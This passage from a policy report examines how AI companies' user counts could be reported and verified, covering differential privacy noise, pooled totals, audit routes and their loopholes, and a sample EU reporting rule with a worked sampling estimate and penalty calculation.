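The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy and more noise. If ε is 0.1, the noise is less than 30 about 95% of the time, which is negligible in a count of 2 million users but makes a count of 40 people in one town useless. Adding noise therefore works well for thresholds and national totals but poorly for rare events, such as conversations about a particular medical emergency in a small country.

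Companies need a different safeguard when they pool their totals. If an agency publishes that two companies together processed 100 trillion tokens, the one that processed 70 trillion can work out that its rival processed 30 trillion. Statistical agencies therefore usually withhold totals that come from very few companies or that one company dominates. A few companies have most of the AI market, so this rule would block many of the most interesting numbers.

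Pooling can also remove duplicates between services. Suppose one chatbot has 30 million users and another has 20 million. Each company encrypts its users' email addresses in a way that allows matching without revealing them, and a neutral party finds that 12 million appear on both lists. The combined total is then 38 million users, not 50 million. People who use a different address for each service still count twice.

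An outsider can check the published software and test whether it adds the right amount of noise, but these checks don't show whether the company put in true data. If the company leaves out a country or includes automated accounts, the software will still add noise to the wrong total. Somebody still has to check the input, so this method is more useful for publishing a verified figure than for verifying one.

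| Route | Who checks, and against what | Who pays | What stays secret | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA count and audit | An auditor the company hires, against the company's own definition and procedures | The company | Logs and most of the method | Report a number just under the threshold, so that no audit follows |
| Stock-market filing | Mainly the company's own staff, with lawsuits as a deterrent | The company | Logs and much of the method | Choose a flattering measure and drop it later |
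| Audience measurement | An accounting firm or joint industry body, against an agreed standard | Measurement firms, publishers and advertisers | Detailed audit findings | Fake the underlying records |
| Confidential return | Agency staff, against earlier returns and, for electricity, meter readings | Taxpayers, plus company staff time | Each company's answers | Don't respond |
| Pooled or noisy totals | Nobody, unless an auditor checks the input | The companies taking part | Everything except the totals | Leave some users out of the data |

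### Proposals for standard reporting, and the objections

For several years, researchers have asked AI companies for usage figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, graded ten developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including their number of users. It found that none disclosed much about the effects of its main model once people were using it.

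Lawmakers have done more to require reporting on specific harms. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to report how many users they have, so the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A report of 5,000 referrals could come from a service with 100,000 users or 100 million.

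In the EU, the most common request is for a single counting method. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* urged the Commission to publish one quickly, and Garot thinks the court rulings should oblige it to. The European Commission (2023) told companies that until then they have to work from the DSA's own provisions and recitals.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors, but none of their public commitments would require the auditors to examine usage figures. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will each form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January,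 and each company aims to hold a board review that month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Auditors may still need usage data, depending on how the companies write their standards. If the standards use rates, such as one serious failure per million agent tasks, a careful auditor would check both the number of failures and the number of tasks. Auditors won't need usage data if the standards are a list of procedures, which is how most DSA audits treat the user count.

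People in the audit business are already asking for rules. An auditor at A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from strict rules. But their worry is consistent with experience under the DSA, where a light test of X's user count and a more thorough test of Google Play's led to the same verdict.

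Companies usually object that usage figures are trade secrets. This argument is weak for user counts, which OpenAI, Google and Meta announce when the numbers are impressive. It is much stronger for tokens sold to business customers or capacity at a particular data centre, which could reveal prices and plans to competitors. Those figures are better reported confidentially.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because a company that links people's phones, browsers and accounts to count them more accurately is also tracking them more closely. DSA Observatory raised this worry about the EU's user counts. A search company such as DuckDuckGo, which avoids tracking, would have to change its business to produce an exact number. Sampling can avoid most of this, because a company can estimate its duplicates without linking everyone's devices.

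Audits are a burden for small firms, but simple counts are not. If an audit costs €500,000, that is one cent per user for a service with 50 million users and €5 per user for one with 100,000. A rule can solve this by asking small services for only a one-sentence report, with no audit.

### A sample reporting rule

The rule below is for AI assistants in the EU. It starts with the DSA's six-monthly count and adds the requirements whose absence caused the disputes over ChatGPT, Telegram and Roblox.

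| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of AI assistants with at least 5 million active accounts and browsers a month in the EU; smaller ones state only that they are below that level |
| Unit | People, with accounts and logged-out browsers also shown separately |
| Period | Each calendar month, reported every three months |
| Definition | A person in the EU who sent at least one request and received an answer in the provider's own app, website or built-in assistant |
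| Audit | Every year for providers with at least 30 million accounts and browsers; a recount of one month from raw logs and a random sample of 2,000 accounts and browsers |
| Penalty | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for a knowingly false figure; no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects within 60 days of finding it |
| Publication | Monthly figures, range, method and corrections on a public page within 30 days of the end of the quarter |

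The audit starts at 30 million users because a service with 45 million would have to leave a third of them out of its count to avoid it. Someone who only opens the app doesn't count as a user. The definition also excludes use through the API, which providers would instead report in tokens to a statistical agency.

The provider pays the auditor, but the regulator assigns the auditor for three years, so a provider can't replace a critical one. The auditor chooses which month to recount after that month has ended, and runs its own script on the provider's systems. This guards against the trick that worked at Frank, where the company prepared the data for the check. It also means that users' records never leave the provider.

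A recount shows whether the number of accounts and browsers is right, but not how many people are behind them. For that, the auditor draws accounts and browsers at random and has the provider show each one a short question: how many accounts and browsers did you use for this service last month? Someone who used two has two chances of being in the sample, so each of those answers counts as half a person. The auditor identifies automated accounts from their activity and counts them as zero. In an invented sample of 2,000:

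| Accounts and browsers used by the same person | Number in the sample | Each counts as | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,460 | 1 | 1,460 |
| Two | 400 | ½ | 200 |
| Four | 100 | ¼ | 25 |
| Automated, no person | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,685 |

people = accounts and browsers × (1,685 ÷ 2,000)

If the recount finds 50 million accounts and browsers, the estimate is about 42.1 million people. The 95% margin of error from chance is only about 0.6 million either way, so the service is below the threshold even though its raw count is above it.

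Missing answers are a bigger source of error than chance. If only a quarter of the people asked reply, and the accounts and browsers of those who don't reply represent 0.7 of a person each on average, the estimate falls to about 37 million. People also forget old accounts and cleared cookies, so the true number could be lower still. The auditor would publish the estimate and how much the most plausible errors would change it. If those errors would move the service across the threshold, the regulator would ask for a larger sample.

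A sensible limit on the error an auditor tolerates is half the margin between the reported figure and the threshold, and never more than 5%. The auditor could accept an error of at most 1.7% for a reported figure of 46.6 million, and up to 5% for a service with 150 million users.

The penalty has to make cheating a bad bet:

fine > money saved by a false figure ÷ chance of getting caught

If a provider saves €20 million a year by staying below the threshold, and an audit catches half of all false figures, the fine has to exceed €40 million to make false reporting unprofitable. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) gives the DSA's maximum fine for breaches of the extra duties as 6% of annual turnover. That is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, but only €30 million for a company with half that turnover, so the regulator would need more frequent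 audits or a minimum fine for the smaller company. The exemption for honest mistakes matters too, because without it a company in Twitter's position would have a reason to keep quiet about its mistake.

Parts of the publication rule already exist elsewhere in EU law. The annex to the Digital Markets Act, as reproduced by Prighter, makes companies explain their counting method, the risk of counting too many or too few users, and how they addressed that risk. If the Commission doubts the data, the company must supply an alternative measure. The sample rule would also require at least two months of figures under both the old and new methods whenever a provider changes how it counts.

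A published entry might read: "June 2027: 41 million accounts and 9 million logged-out browsers, used by about 42 million people (41.5 to 42.7 million allowing only for sampling error; about 37 million if people who did not answer the survey have more duplicates). Definition unchanged since January 2027. Auditor's recount: June 2027." A statement like Telegram's, which gave no number, would not comply.
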